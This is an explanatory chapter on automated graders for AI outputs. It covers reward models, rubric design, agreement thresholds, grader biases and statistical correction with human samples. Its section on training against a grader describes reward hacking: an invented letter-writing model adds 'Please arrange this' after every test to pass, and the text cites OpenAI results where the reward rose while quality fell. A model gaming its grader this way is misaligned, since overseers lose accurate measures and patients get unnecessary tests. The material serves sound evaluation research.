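Suppose the model gives one letter a reward of 2 and another a reward of 1. The formula predicts that Dr Osei will prefer the first letter with a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. If she does, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If she prefers the other letter, the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. In that case, training adjusts the model to narrow or reverse the gap between the rewards, and the adjustment is larger when the gap in favour of the wrong letter is wider. If raters preferred the first letter in 73 out of 100 comparisons, a gap of 1 would fit their choices best, so the model can represent how much raters disagree as well as which letter most of them preferred.

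Only the difference between rewards affects the loss. Rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same probabilities as 2 and 1, so the hospital can use the rewards to rank letters but not to tell whether any letter is safe to send. To set a pass mark, it would need some letters with pass-or-fail labels.

It also needs to check what the reward model has learned. If Dr Osei usually prefers shorter letters, the model might reward brevity and ignore whether a letter says who arranges the blood test. Engineers can test this with the same edit the team tried on Dr Osei, which deletes the words that say who should act. If the reward model scores the edited letters higher, it has learned to favour brevity over that information.

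### One rubric or many criteria?

Anyone writing instructions for a prompted model has to decide whether to give it the whole rubric at once or have it check each criterion separately. Dev and colleagues compared five methods:

- A single rubric went to the model in one prompt, with the instructions and the output to score.
- In metaprompting, a model first rewrote the rubric to make it more detailed.
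- The list-of-items method scored each item on an expert's checklist separately and added up the results.
- In criteria decomposition, a model split the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and an algorithm chose how much weight each should have.
- A program called DSPy tried out different prompts automatically and kept the one that did best on a practice set.

They tested these methods with five language models on four sets of expert-scored work: 235 persuasive essays by school students, 48 answers to biology questions, 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA, and 596 chatbot responses to harmful requests. The table shows GPT-4.1's average distance from the experts' scores, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the full length of the scale.

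| Method | Essays | Biology answers | DNA orders | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.120 | 0.038 | 0.098 |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.436 |
| List of items | not tested | 0.144 | 0.086 | not tested |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | not tested | not tested | 0.235 |
| DSPy | 0.202 | 0.122 | 0.188 | 0.469 |

The single rubric was the best or nearly the best in every column. Decomposition did worse than the single rubric with all five models on both sets where Dev and colleagues tried it, though the difference for GPT-4.1 on essays was negligible. Lists of items seemed to help three of the smaller models with the biology answers, perhaps because those models had trouble applying many criteria at once. RAND's headline result is that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but that reduction is relative to weak baseline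 graders, not the other four methods.

With a plain rubric, GPT-4.1 came at least as close to the experts' scores as small groups of non-experts did, for less than a thousandth of the cost.

These results don't show that detailed criteria are bad, because the single-rubric method also used them. For the biology answers, it gave the model a whole expert checklist of up to 22 items in one prompt. Decomposition changed several things at once, since a model wrote the criteria and an algorithm used artificial answers to set their weights. Dev and colleagues suspect that both decomposition and DSPy fitted these artificial answers too closely. They didn't test reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and might handle complicated instructions better.

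The single rubric may also have succeeded because it kept the wording that the experts had used, while metaprompting and decomposition replaced it. A grader with a rewritten rubric may apply it well and still disagree with scores that people gave under the old one. This can't be the whole explanation, because the list-of-items method kept the experts' criteria and still did worse than the single rubric on the DNA orders with every model.

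OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach. It asked AI agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers by writing all the code themselves. Together, the rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria. OpenAI spent several weeks per paper writing the rubric with one of the paper's authors, and kept splitting the criteria until an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes.

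Each rubric is a tree. The whole task is at the top, the paper's main results are below it, and the criteria at the bottom cover whether the code is correct, ran, and produced results that match the paper's. Every criterion has a weight, and the score at each higher level is the weighted average of the scores below it. If one part with a weight of 2 passes and another with a weight of 1 fails, the level above scores 2/3. An agent can get partial credit for correct code even if it never produces the final result.

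A human expert needed tens of hours to score one attempt to reproduce a paper. OpenAI's model grader checks each criterion separately. It receives the paper, the rubric and only the ten most relevant files from the attempt, because the full code is often too long for the model to read at once. To test the grader, Starace and colleagues built JudgeEval from partial reproductions of five papers. They wrote some of these from scratch and made others by modifying the original authors' code, then scored every criterion by hand.

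| Model used as the grader | F1 against human scores | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

OpenAI chose o3-mini because o1 cost more than twelve times as much for almost the same result. Starace and colleagues consider o3-mini a reasonable substitute for a human, but less accurate than an expert. The models and prices are now old. JudgeEval also covers only five papers, and its partial reproductions, which people made for a test, may contain different mistakes from those AI agents make.

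A grader can judge most criteria correctly and still give an inaccurate total. Suppose an agent meets 20% of the criteria, all with equal weight. The grader passes 85% of the criteria that the agent met, but also passes 20% of those it didn't. The grader is right on 81% of the criteria, yet it gives the agent 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 33%. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many criteria, but a tendency to pass unmet criteria does not, and it inflates the scores of weak agents the most. Developers should therefore compare total scores with human totals as well as checking individual verdicts.

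PaperBench's and RAND's findings are compatible, because neither study tested the other's approach. RAND's essays were short enough to judge as a whole, which is how experts had scored them. A PaperBench attempt may contain far more code than a model can read at once, and the people who scored JudgeEval used the same small criteria as the grader. A team can reasonably start by giving the grader the human raters' rubric in its original form. It can split the rubric when different criteria require different evidence or when the output is too long, then check on the development set whether splitting helped.

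### When a formula beats the expert it copies

Psychologists found decades ago that a simple formula fitted to someone's past judgements can be more accurate than the person, so a grader built from an expert's scores could be better than the expert.

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists, who had judged from 11 personality questionnaire scores how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best predicted that psychologist's ratings. He didn't use the patients' actual diagnoses to fit these formulas, yet 86% of the formulas matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists they were based on. When he fitted the formulas to only about 123 patients and tested them on the other patients, they were more accurate than the psychologists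 in 79% of the comparisons.

The formulas won because they were consistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same scores differently on different days, while a formula always gives the same answer. On the other hand, a formula loses any insight that a weighted sum can't express. Goldberg used an existing equation to compare the two effects:

accuracy of the formula = G × Rₑ

accuracy of the person = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

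Accuracy here is the correlation with the true diagnosis. Rₑ measures how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnosis, and Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum predicts the psychologist's ratings. G measures how closely those two weighted sums agree, and C measures how much valid insight the psychologist has beyond them.

For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The formula's accuracy was 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist kept only 77% of that, or 0.24, and gained about 0.05 through extra insight. The total, 0.29, is close to the 0.28 average Goldberg measured. Both the formula and the psychologist had low accuracy, and the difference between them was small. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave 0.35, better than the typical formula, because averaging also removes random inconsistency. But it requires 29 people to judge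 every patient.

Robyn Dawes found a similar result in 1971 for admissions to a graduate programme in psychology at the University of Oregon. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) reports how well different methods predicted the ratings that students later received from their teachers. The admissions committee's judgements correlated 0.19 with those ratings, and a formula that copied the committee correlated 0.25. A formula that gave equal weight to test scores, past grades and the quality of the student's previous college correlated 0.48. The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, so the exact gap is uncertain.

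Equal weights also did better than the copied formulas in four other datasets. Random weights did about as well as the copies or better in most of them, as long as each factor counted in the right direction. This undermines the idea that the formulas had captured something special about how experts weigh evidence. Dawes concludes that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining it. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the individual features they had recorded did.

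The finding holds best when people can record the relevant features separately and each feature points in the same direction whatever the others are. The expert should also be inconsistent and have little valid insight that depends on unusual combinations of features. These conditions occur outside psychology. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) reports three studies in which formulas based on managers' own past decisions improved production decisions in companies. But many outputs don't meet these conditions. Advice to stop taking a medicine may be essential in one letter and dangerous in another, so no fixed number of points for including it would work.

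Unlike a weighted sum of 11 numbers, a language model that reads a whole letter can also pick up irrelevant features, and it may give the same letter different scores on different runs. Dawes's results support a more modest design, in which a person or a model judges each criterion separately and a simple formula combines the results. RAND's experience with decomposition suggests that the criteria still have to be good. If the expert is consistently wrong about something, such as which symptoms need urgent attention, any grader built from the expert's scores is likely to copy the mistake.

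Goldberg could tell that the formulas were better because the patients had diagnoses that didn't depend on the 29 psychologists. If Dr Osei's verdict is the only ground truth, every difference between her and the grader counts as the grader's mistake, even when the grader is right. To find out whether the grader is more reliable than Dr Osei, the hospital would need to check something else, such as whether the patients got their blood tests.

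## When does an automated grader match people well enough to replace them?

An automated grader can replace people on a task if its mistakes would do no more harm than theirs. Developers usually judge this by how often the grader agrees with human scores. How much agreement is enough depends on how well people agree with one another, which outputs the grader gets wrong, and what the scores are for. Testing companies faced these questions decades before language models existed, because they had huge numbers of student essays to grade.

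### Essay scoring

In 1966 the psychologist Ellis Page described a computer program that graded school essays. It couldn't judge style or reasoning, so it counted things that tend to go with them, such as words, commas and unusual vocabulary. Page fitted a weighted sum of these counts to human grades, much as Goldberg later did with psychologists' diagnoses. The program agreed with individual human judges about as well as the judges agreed with one another.

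But length doesn't make an essay good, and a student who knows what the scoring program counts can pad an essay to raise its score. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of a writing programme at MIT, and a group of students built a generator of nonsense essays that earned high marks from commercial scoring software. Tests on essays by students who weren't trying to fool the software hadn't revealed this weakness.

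The Educational Testing Service, which runs the GRE and TOEFL exams, turned its experience into guidelines. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, set three numerical thresholds that the field still uses:

| What to measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Agreement between the program and people | At least 0.70 |
| Loss compared with agreement between two people | At most 0.10 |
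| Difference between the program's average score and people's | At most 0.15 standard deviations |

Agreement here means a correlation or a quadratic weighted kappa, in which a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point one. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference between each essay's two scores to the average squared difference expected if the scores were paired at random. If those averages are 0.5 and 2.0, kappa is 1 − 0.5/2.0 = 0.75. The 0.70 threshold has a rough justification, since a correlation of 0.70 means that the program's scores account for about half (0.70² = 0.49) of the variation in the human scores.

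Each threshold catches a problem that the others miss. If two people agree at 0.85 and the program agrees with them at 0.72, it passes the first test but fails the second because its agreement is 0.13 lower. If people agree at only 0.55 and the program agrees with them equally well, it passes the second and fails the first. A program can also rank essays almost perfectly and still score everyone slightly too high. If human scores average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1, a program that averages 3.7 is 0.2 standard deviations too high, which is over the limit, and some students would pass because of it. The limit for subgroups of students is stricter, at 0.10, because a program that is fair on average may still score people with a particular first language too low.

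Besides agreement, Williamson and colleagues wanted to know whether the program's abilities suited the purpose of the test, whether its scores were related to independent measures of the same skill, whether it worked on new tasks, and how it affected the people taking the test. For high-stakes tests, they were writing about programs that complement human scorers, which don't have to meet as high a standard as programs that replace them. Texas uses both machines and people to score its state school tests, and the Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* lists exact agreement and quadratic weighted kappa among its measures.

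### The Alternative Annotator Test

A developer with a grader at 0.68 may still wonder whether it would be a worse choice than hiring another person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer:

1. At least three people and the grader score the same outputs, usually 50 to 100 of them.
2. Leave out one person. For each output, see how many of the remaining people that person agrees with, and how many the grader agrees with.
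3. Calculate how often the grader does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the grader. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the grader's figure is significantly higher than the person's figure minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the grader is. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the people are experts, whose time costs most, and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers.
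5. Do the same for each of the other people, and correct for the number of tests. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose that Dr Osei, two colleagues and a model grader each score 100 letters at the invented hospital.

| Letters | Dr Osei | Dr Lund | Dr Rao | Grader | Who agrees better with Dr Lund and Dr Rao? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Tie |
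| 21–40 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Grader |
| 41–60 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Tie |
| 61–80 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Dr Osei |
| 81–100 | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Tie |

With Dr Osei left out, the grader does at least as well as she does on 80 of the 100 letters, and she does at least as well as the grader on 80. The difference between these shares is 0, and the allowance for experts is 0.2. The difference has a standard deviation of 0.64 across the letters, so the test statistic is (0 − 0.2) / (0.64 / √100), or about −3.1. This is significant, so the grader wins against her. Leaving out Dr Rao gives the same figures. Dr Lund does at least as well as the grader on all 100 letters, which raises the difference to the full allowance of 0.2, so the grader doesn't win against him. The grader passes because it wins against two of the three doctors.

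Yet this grader passed all 20 letters that every doctor failed. The test counts those letters as losses, but the grader makes up for them on letters where the doctors disagree. A hospital that wants to stop bad letters should therefore also measure recall on the letters that doctors clearly reject. The result also depends heavily on the allowance, ε. When ε is 0.1, the statistic falls to −1.6 and the grader doesn't win against any of the doctors.

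Calderon and colleagues tested six models, all now old, on ten datasets. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with some way of prompting it. Results often varied between criteria for the same material, which a single result for the whole rubric would hide. For example, when the task was to describe photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour features, but the models did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

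The test requires the same people to score every output, which large crowdsourcing projects rarely arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human scores for each output and computes Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one of the three with the grader's score and computes alpha again. The grader passes if the replacement raises disagreement (1 − alpha) by no more than 10%, with a margin for chance. For example, if people's alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by up to 0.04 before that margin is applied.

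Of 201 combinations of a model and a dataset, 71 passed the test, or 95 if each model used the prompting method that suited it best. The photographs in one dataset have known labels, so they could be used to check the test itself. Eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

### When people barely agree

If a grader agrees with people as often as they agree with each other, that is strong evidence of its accuracy when people nearly always agree, but weak evidence when they often disagree. Suppose that good and bad outputs are equally common, and that two raters each give the right verdict 75% of the time, with independent mistakes. They will agree on 62.5% of outputs. A grader that also agrees with each of them 62.5% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of theirs, is wrong on a quarter of the outputs. A perfect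 grader would agree with each rater 75% of the time, so a good grader on a task like this should agree with the raters more often than they agree with each other. If the grader and the raters share a weakness, such as trusting confident answers, the grader could reach the raters' level of agreement while being less accurate than they are.

In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (Globerson, Keeling and colleagues, 2026), young adults worked on group tasks with AI teammates, and two education experts scored how well each participant resolved conflicts and managed the project. The experts' agreement with each other, measured by kappa, was only 0.45 to 0.64, even after several rounds of calibration. A model grader agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, and the researchers then used the grader alone to compare different versions of their system.

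The grader may be adequate for comparing group averages, because random errors largely cancel out, and Globerson and colleagues say that the human scores gave similar results. Using it to tell a participant that they are bad at resolving conflict would be much riskier, because two experts might have disagreed about the same conversation. GDPval's and HealthBench's graders also look close to human partly because the experts disagreed with each other so often.

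When people agree very little with each other, even a useless grader can pass. Suppose people's alpha is 0.05. Replacing one of three raters with random guesses leaves only one of the three pairs with two people in it, so alpha falls to about a third of 0.05, or 0.02. That loss of 0.03 is within the 10% margin, which is 0.095 in this case. By the same reasoning, people's alpha has to be above roughly 0.13 before random guessing clearly fails. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, random graders started to pass when people's alpha dropped below 0.1. They recommend running the test only if it is at least 0.2. Calderon and colleagues also warn that a researcher could choose weak raters to make a model look good, so anyone who reports a pass should say who the raters were and how well they agreed.

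### How graders do on different tasks

The best recent result comes from a benchmark of professional work that Google DeepMind published in November 2026. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) describes 200 tasks in which an AI agent reads documents such as blueprints, X-rays and maps, and produces a file such as a report or spreadsheet. The rubrics average 71 criteria, each with an expected value, tolerance or property. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna grades the files by viewing the finished pages as images and running code to inspect details such as spreadsheet formulas.

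Three experts independently checked one output for each of 50 tasks. They agreed with one another on 99.8% of criteria, and the grader agreed with them on 96.2% (kappa 0.91). Singh and colleagues describe this as matching 96.4% of human agreement. By the same figures, the grader disagreed with the experts 19 times as often as they disagreed with one another (3.8% against 0.2%).

The grader passed 7.1% of the criteria that most of the experts failed, for instance by crediting a correct number when the output gave a different final answer. It failed 2.1% of the criteria that most of them passed. Its total scores correlated 0.97 with the experts' totals, so it is good for comparing agents. But it would be poor at certifying that a piece of work is faultless, because at an error rate of 3.8%, it would make nearly three mistakes on average when grading a rubric of 71 criteria. If those mistakes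 were independent, it would grade only about 6% of such rubrics without error.

Automated graders of mathematical proofs are also more reliable on averages than on individual proofs. IMO-GradingBench, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, contains 1,000 solutions to olympiad-style problems with scores from human experts. Model graders of that time could rank AI systems much as the experts did when their scores were averaged over many proofs, but they often gave an individual proof the wrong grade. Proofs, like long rubrics, are hard to score because one false step can undo everything after it. Models have become far better at mathematics since then, so their error rates are probably lower now.

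Literature reviews have been much harder for automated graders. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 105 researchers to compare pairs of reviews on topics they knew, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. Two models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, judged a sample of the same pairs. The middle column of figures is for Qwen3-235B.

| Question | Experts with one another | Grader with experts | Graders with each other |
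|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 83% | 59% | 78% |
| Support for claims | 56% | 55% | 75% |
| Structure | 64% | 60% | 75% |
| Suggestions for research | 56% | 62% | 74% |
| Overall usefulness | 86% | 61% | 75% |

Zhao and colleagues' figures show that the graders agreed more often than the experts did on structure and suggestions, although they write the opposite. On suggestions, the grader even agreed with the experts more often than the experts agreed with one another. Anyone using human agreement as the standard would have approved the grader for that question, even though 62% agreement is not far above a coin toss.

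In the overall ranking, experts put the human-written reviews first out of ten, and the grader put them eighth. Zhao and colleagues report a rank correlation of only 0.47 between the grader's ranking and the experts'. But almost all of the difference between the two published rankings comes from the human reviews. Without them, the rank correlation for the nine AI systems is 0.97. A developer could have used this grader to find the best AI system, but its results would have been badly misleading about whether AI had caught up with people.

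Zhao and colleagues then gave the grader examples of expert verdicts, along with research suggestions from the human-written reviews. Its rank correlation with the experts rose substantially, to 0.79. But those reviews were also being ranked, so the grader may partly have learned to reward text that resembles them.

These results suggest that graders come close to people when an expert has already written the judgement into the rubric, and do worse when they have to make it themselves. The results don't prove this, because too much else differed. The MKA grader was a recent model with detailed instructions and tools, while the literature graders were older models with a minimal prompt. Singh and colleagues also tested only the more important criteria and removed some of the easy passes.

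High human agreement also doesn't guarantee that a model will do well. On the Loneliness dataset, human raters had an alpha of 0.90, but every model that Omar and colleagues tried failed, and even the best lowered alpha to 0.61. A fairer test of the pattern would have one grader apply both factual and judgement-based criteria to the same outputs, and compare it with the same experts on each type of criterion.

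### Biases that an average hides

Two automated graders can agree with people equally often but differ in how much their mistakes distort the results. Random mistakes mostly cancel out over many outputs, but if a grader favours one company's model, scoring more outputs will make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

| Possible bias | A way to test for it |
|---|---|
| Preference for its own style | See whether the grader puts a wider gap between two systems than people do |
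| Preference for length | Pad some outputs without adding anything useful, and score them again |
| Preference for the first or second answer | Show each pair in both orders |
| Mistakes that all graders share | Have people score outputs on which the graders agree |

Google DeepMind chose an OpenAI model as its grader to avoid favouring Google's Gemini. Singh and colleagues saw no sign that the grader favoured OpenAI's models instead, since GPT-6 Astra came last of the four agents they tested. This is only mildly reassuring, because a different grader might have put Astra even further behind the others.

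Order effects are the easiest to deal with. If a grader picks the first answer 60% of the time when two answers are equally good, a system whose answers always come first will seem to be better. Random ordering removes this advantage from the average, but the order still affects individual close verdicts. To find these, the developer can have the grader judge each pair in both orders and count the pair as a tie if the verdict changes.

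Using several graders helps least with the mistakes they share. In the literature study, the two graders agreed with each other on overall usefulness more often than the main grader agreed with the experts, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right.

### Separating strictness from favouritism

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, offer a way to measure several of these effects at once. Their framework, from the UK's AISI, treats each score as a sum of separate influences:

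score = baseline + strictness of the grader + quality of the system + favouritism of this grader towards this system + difficulty of the question

The sum is on a hidden continuous scale. The method also estimates the cut-offs that turn the sum into the scores people see, because moving from 9 to 10 may take a bigger improvement than moving from 5 to 6. The same approach works for pass-or-fail verdicts and for counts of errors.

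In an invented example, the hospital compares letters written by models A and B. Doctors score each letter out of 10, and so does a grader built on model A.

| Scorer | Average for model A | Average for model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Grader | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The grader is stricter than the doctors, scoring 1.5 points lower on average, but this doesn't distort the comparison between models. The doctors also prefer model A, so the grader's preference for A isn't suspicious on its own. However, the grader's gap between the models is one point wider than the doctors', which could be favouritism. If A's letters tend to be longer, including letter length in the calculation would show whether the extra point comes from a preference for long letters.

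The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each influence. With only 20 letters, the range for favouritism might run from −1 to 3, and the hospital would know it needed more scores before concluding that the grader showed favouritism.

The framework can also explain a poor agreement figure. In one example from Dubois and colleagues, Krippendorff's alpha between people and graders is below zero. It rises substantially after they subtract each scorer's average strictness, because the people had scored more generously than the graders throughout. A developer can correct a consistent difference like this by adjusting the scores or the grader's instructions, whereas random disagreement would have required a better grader.

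All of these examples use simulated data, so they show that the method can find biases the researchers planted, but not how large such biases are in real graders. The method can estimate only the influences that someone thought to include. Because it uses human scores as the reference, it can't detect a bias that people and the grader share.

### Training a model against the grader

A grader may agree well with people until somebody uses it to train a model. Training reinforces outputs that score high, including those the grader scores too high by mistake.

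The effect appears even without any training, when a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the answers vary in true quality with a standard deviation of 1, and the grader adds random errors of the same size. The best-scoring answer out of 16 will score about 2.5 points above average, but its true quality will be only about 1.25 points above average, because the other half of the apparent gain comes from grading errors.

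Training a model against an automated grader can make its output worse, as well as lead the grader to overrate it. In OpenAI's early work on summaries, people at first preferred the summaries of a model trained against a reward model. With more training, the reward kept rising, but people liked the summaries less.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this systematically in 2022. Human scores for so many outputs would have cost too much, so they let one large reward model play the part of the human raters and trained other reward models to imitate it. When they selected the best of many answers using an imitation, the true gain followed a simple curve:

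true gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from the model's usual ones, α is how useful the imitation is at the start, and β is how quickly its errors reduce the gain. If α is 0.8 and β is 0.1, quality peaks when d is 4. When d reaches 8, the whole gain is gone, though the imitation's score is still rising. With reinforcement learning, quality also rose and then fell, but the curve had a slightly different shape. Quality rose for longer before falling when the imitation was larger or trained on more data.

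At the hospital, the grader fails any letter that doesn't state who will arrange each follow-up. A model trained against it could learn to write "Please arrange this" after every test, even tests the hospital has already booked. The letters would pass, and family doctors would order unnecessary blood tests. The hospital couldn't detect this problem from the grader's agreement with Dr Osei, which was measured on letters from before the training. It needs new human scores for the trained model's letters, and it shouldn't use the same grader both to train the model and to evaluate it.

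### Letting models choose the test questions

Developers can also use a grader to check a benchmark's questions and answers before using it. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, November 2026) found that this can distort the results.

Tang and Qu studied grammar tests made up of sentence pairs such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A language model gets a pair right if it gives a higher probability to the sentence labeled correct. Some pairs have bad labels, meaning that most native speakers don't prefer the sentence labeled correct. Tang and Qu had three recent models look for bad labels in English and Quebec French tests, and compared the models with human judges.

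On the English test, models that chose the better sentence agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did. But only 5.5% of the labels were bad, so a program that approved every pair would also have scored about 94%. The models found only 9% to 20% of the bad labels, and a majority vote of the three models found 11%, while a single person found 47%. These percentages are rough because the English test had only 19 bad labels.

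The models also rejected good pairs, and the ones Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected were harder for other models. For their main analysis, Tang and Qu used Gemini to rate each sentence separately, then tested ten small open models on the pairs. Among pairs that people supported, the open models did 18.9 percentage points worse on the ones Gemini had flagged than on the ones it had accepted. Deleting every pair that Gemini flagged raised the open models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random left it unchanged.

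This is likely because language models tend to find the same sentences confusing. When one model decides which questions are faulty, it removes questions that other models get wrong and people get right. Pairs flagged by a single human judge were also harder than average for the open models, but less so than the pairs Gemini flagged. A Dutch replication, with the whole procedure fixed in advance, found a gap of 13.4 points.

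The order of the ten models barely changed, so a test filtered this way could still rank them, but it would exaggerate how close they are to people. If people reviewed only the pairs that a model flags, they would save many of the good pairs but miss most of the bad labels in the English test, because the models that chose between sentences had accepted at least 80% of those labels.

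## How many outputs must people still score after automation?

After automation, people must keep scoring a random sample large enough to show how the automated grader's mistakes distort the result. A few hundred human scores are usually enough to estimate the overall pass rate to within about five percentage points, whether the grader scores ten thousand outputs or a million. Smaller margins require many more scores, and some changes, such as a new model, require a fresh sample.

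### Correcting the grader's total

In a two-stage design, the grader scores every output, and people score a random sample and use it to correct the grader's total. Suppose the grader at the invented hospital passes 80% of 10,000 letters. Dr Osei then scores a random 200 of the 10,000 before seeing the grader's verdicts, so that they can't sway hers.

| | Grader passes | Grader fails |
|---|---|---|
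| Dr Osei passes | 138 | 8 |
| Dr Osei fails | 22 | 32 |

The grader and Dr Osei agree on 170 of the 200 letters, or 85%. But the grader passed 22 letters that she failed, and failed only 8 that she passed, so its 80% pass rate is too high.

The simplest correction adds the average difference between Dr Osei's scores and the grader's to the grader's pass rate. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, Dr Osei's score minus the grader's is −1 for 22 letters, +1 for 8 and 0 for the rest. The average is (8 − 22) / 200, or −7 percentage points, which lowers the pass rate from 80% to 73%.

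Another correction uses the grader's hit rates. The grader passed 138 of the 146 letters that Dr Osei passed (94.5%) and failed 32 of the 54 that she failed (59.3%), so it wrongly passes 40.7% of bad letters. If θ is the share of all 10,000 letters that she would pass, then:

0.80 = 0.945 × θ + 0.407 × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives (0.80 − 0.407) / (0.945 − 0.407), which is again 73%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model graders.

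Dr Osei also passed 73% of her sample. The three figures match only because the grader passed exactly 80% of both the sample and the full 10,000, so its scores did not change the estimate. If it had passed 82% of the full 10,000, the sample would probably have contained slightly too few good letters. The estimate would then have risen to 75% using the average difference, or 77% using the hit rates.

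### What 10,000 machine scores are worth

The average-difference method comes from survey sampling. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, built a general framework on the same idea, for combining a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions. It also works for medians and regression coefficients. For an average, the variance of the corrected estimate is:

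variance = V(human − grader) / n + V(grader) / N

V is the variance from one letter to the next, n is the number of letters in the sample (200), and N is the number the grader scored (10,000). The variance is 0.145 for the differences and 0.16 for the grader's scores, so the variance of the estimate is 0.145/200 + 0.16/10,000, or about 0.00074. Dr Osei's scores alone have a variance of 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.197, so without the grader she would have to score 0.197 / 0.00074, or about 266 letters, to get an equally precise estimate. The grader's 10,000 scores add as much precision as about 66 more letters scored by Dr Osei.

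A better weighting gets more out of the same scores. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a number, λ, that sets how much the grader counts:

corrected pass rate = human pass rate in the sample + λ × (grader's pass rate on all outputs − grader's pass rate in the sample)

When λ is 1, this is the same as the average-difference method, and when λ is 0, it ignores the grader. The best value is:

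λ = covariance of human and grader scores / ((1 + n/N) × V(grader))

The covariance is the share of letters that the human scorers and the grader both pass, minus the share that both would pass if their verdicts were unrelated, or 0.69 − 0.73 × 0.80 = 0.106. λ is therefore 0.106 / (1.02 × 0.16), or 0.65. With this λ, the 200 human scores give an estimate about as precise as 307 human scores would without the grader. With a very poor grader, λ is close to 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human scores.

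| Method | Estimate | 95% margin, in points | Equivalent number of human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 80% | ±0.8 | None, because the estimate is biased |
| Dr Osei's sample alone | 73% | ±6.2 | 200 |
| Average difference | 73% | ±5.3 | 266 |
| Average difference, best weighting | 73% | ±5.0 | 307 |
| Hit rates | 73% | ±8.4 | 107 |

The uncorrected figure looks the most precise, but it is the only wrong one. The hit-rate method does worse than ignoring the grader because it divides by the difference between 0.945 and 0.407, which nearly doubles any error in the numerator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples the average-difference method always has a smaller variance than the hit-rate method. In Lee and colleagues' own test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, none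 of seven graders was accurate enough for the hit-rate method to beat human scores alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

An automated grader can agree with a human scorer 85% of the time and still save no work, because all of that agreement could be due to chance. If Dr Osei passed 92% of letters and the grader passed 92% at random, they would agree on about 85% of the letters, but she would still have to score as many as before.

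Prediction-powered inference makes no assumptions about the grader's accuracy, but the basic method requires people to score a random sample of the same outputs that the grader scores. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the predictions must be independent of the human-scored data. If the hospital reused letters that its engineers had studied while revising the grader's instructions, the correction would probably be too small.

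### Reusing an old correction

Human scores cost money, so a team may want to apply last month's correction to this month's outputs. The hit-rate method still works if the pass rate has changed, as long as the grader's hit rates haven't. Suppose the hospital improves its AI until Dr Osei would pass 90% of letters. With the same hit rates, the grader will pass 0.945 × 0.9 + 0.407 × 0.1, or 89%. Subtracting the old 7 points gives 82%, but correcting with the old hit rates gives the right answer, 90%. For the same reason, a team can measure hit rates on a gold set with an unusually high share of failures.

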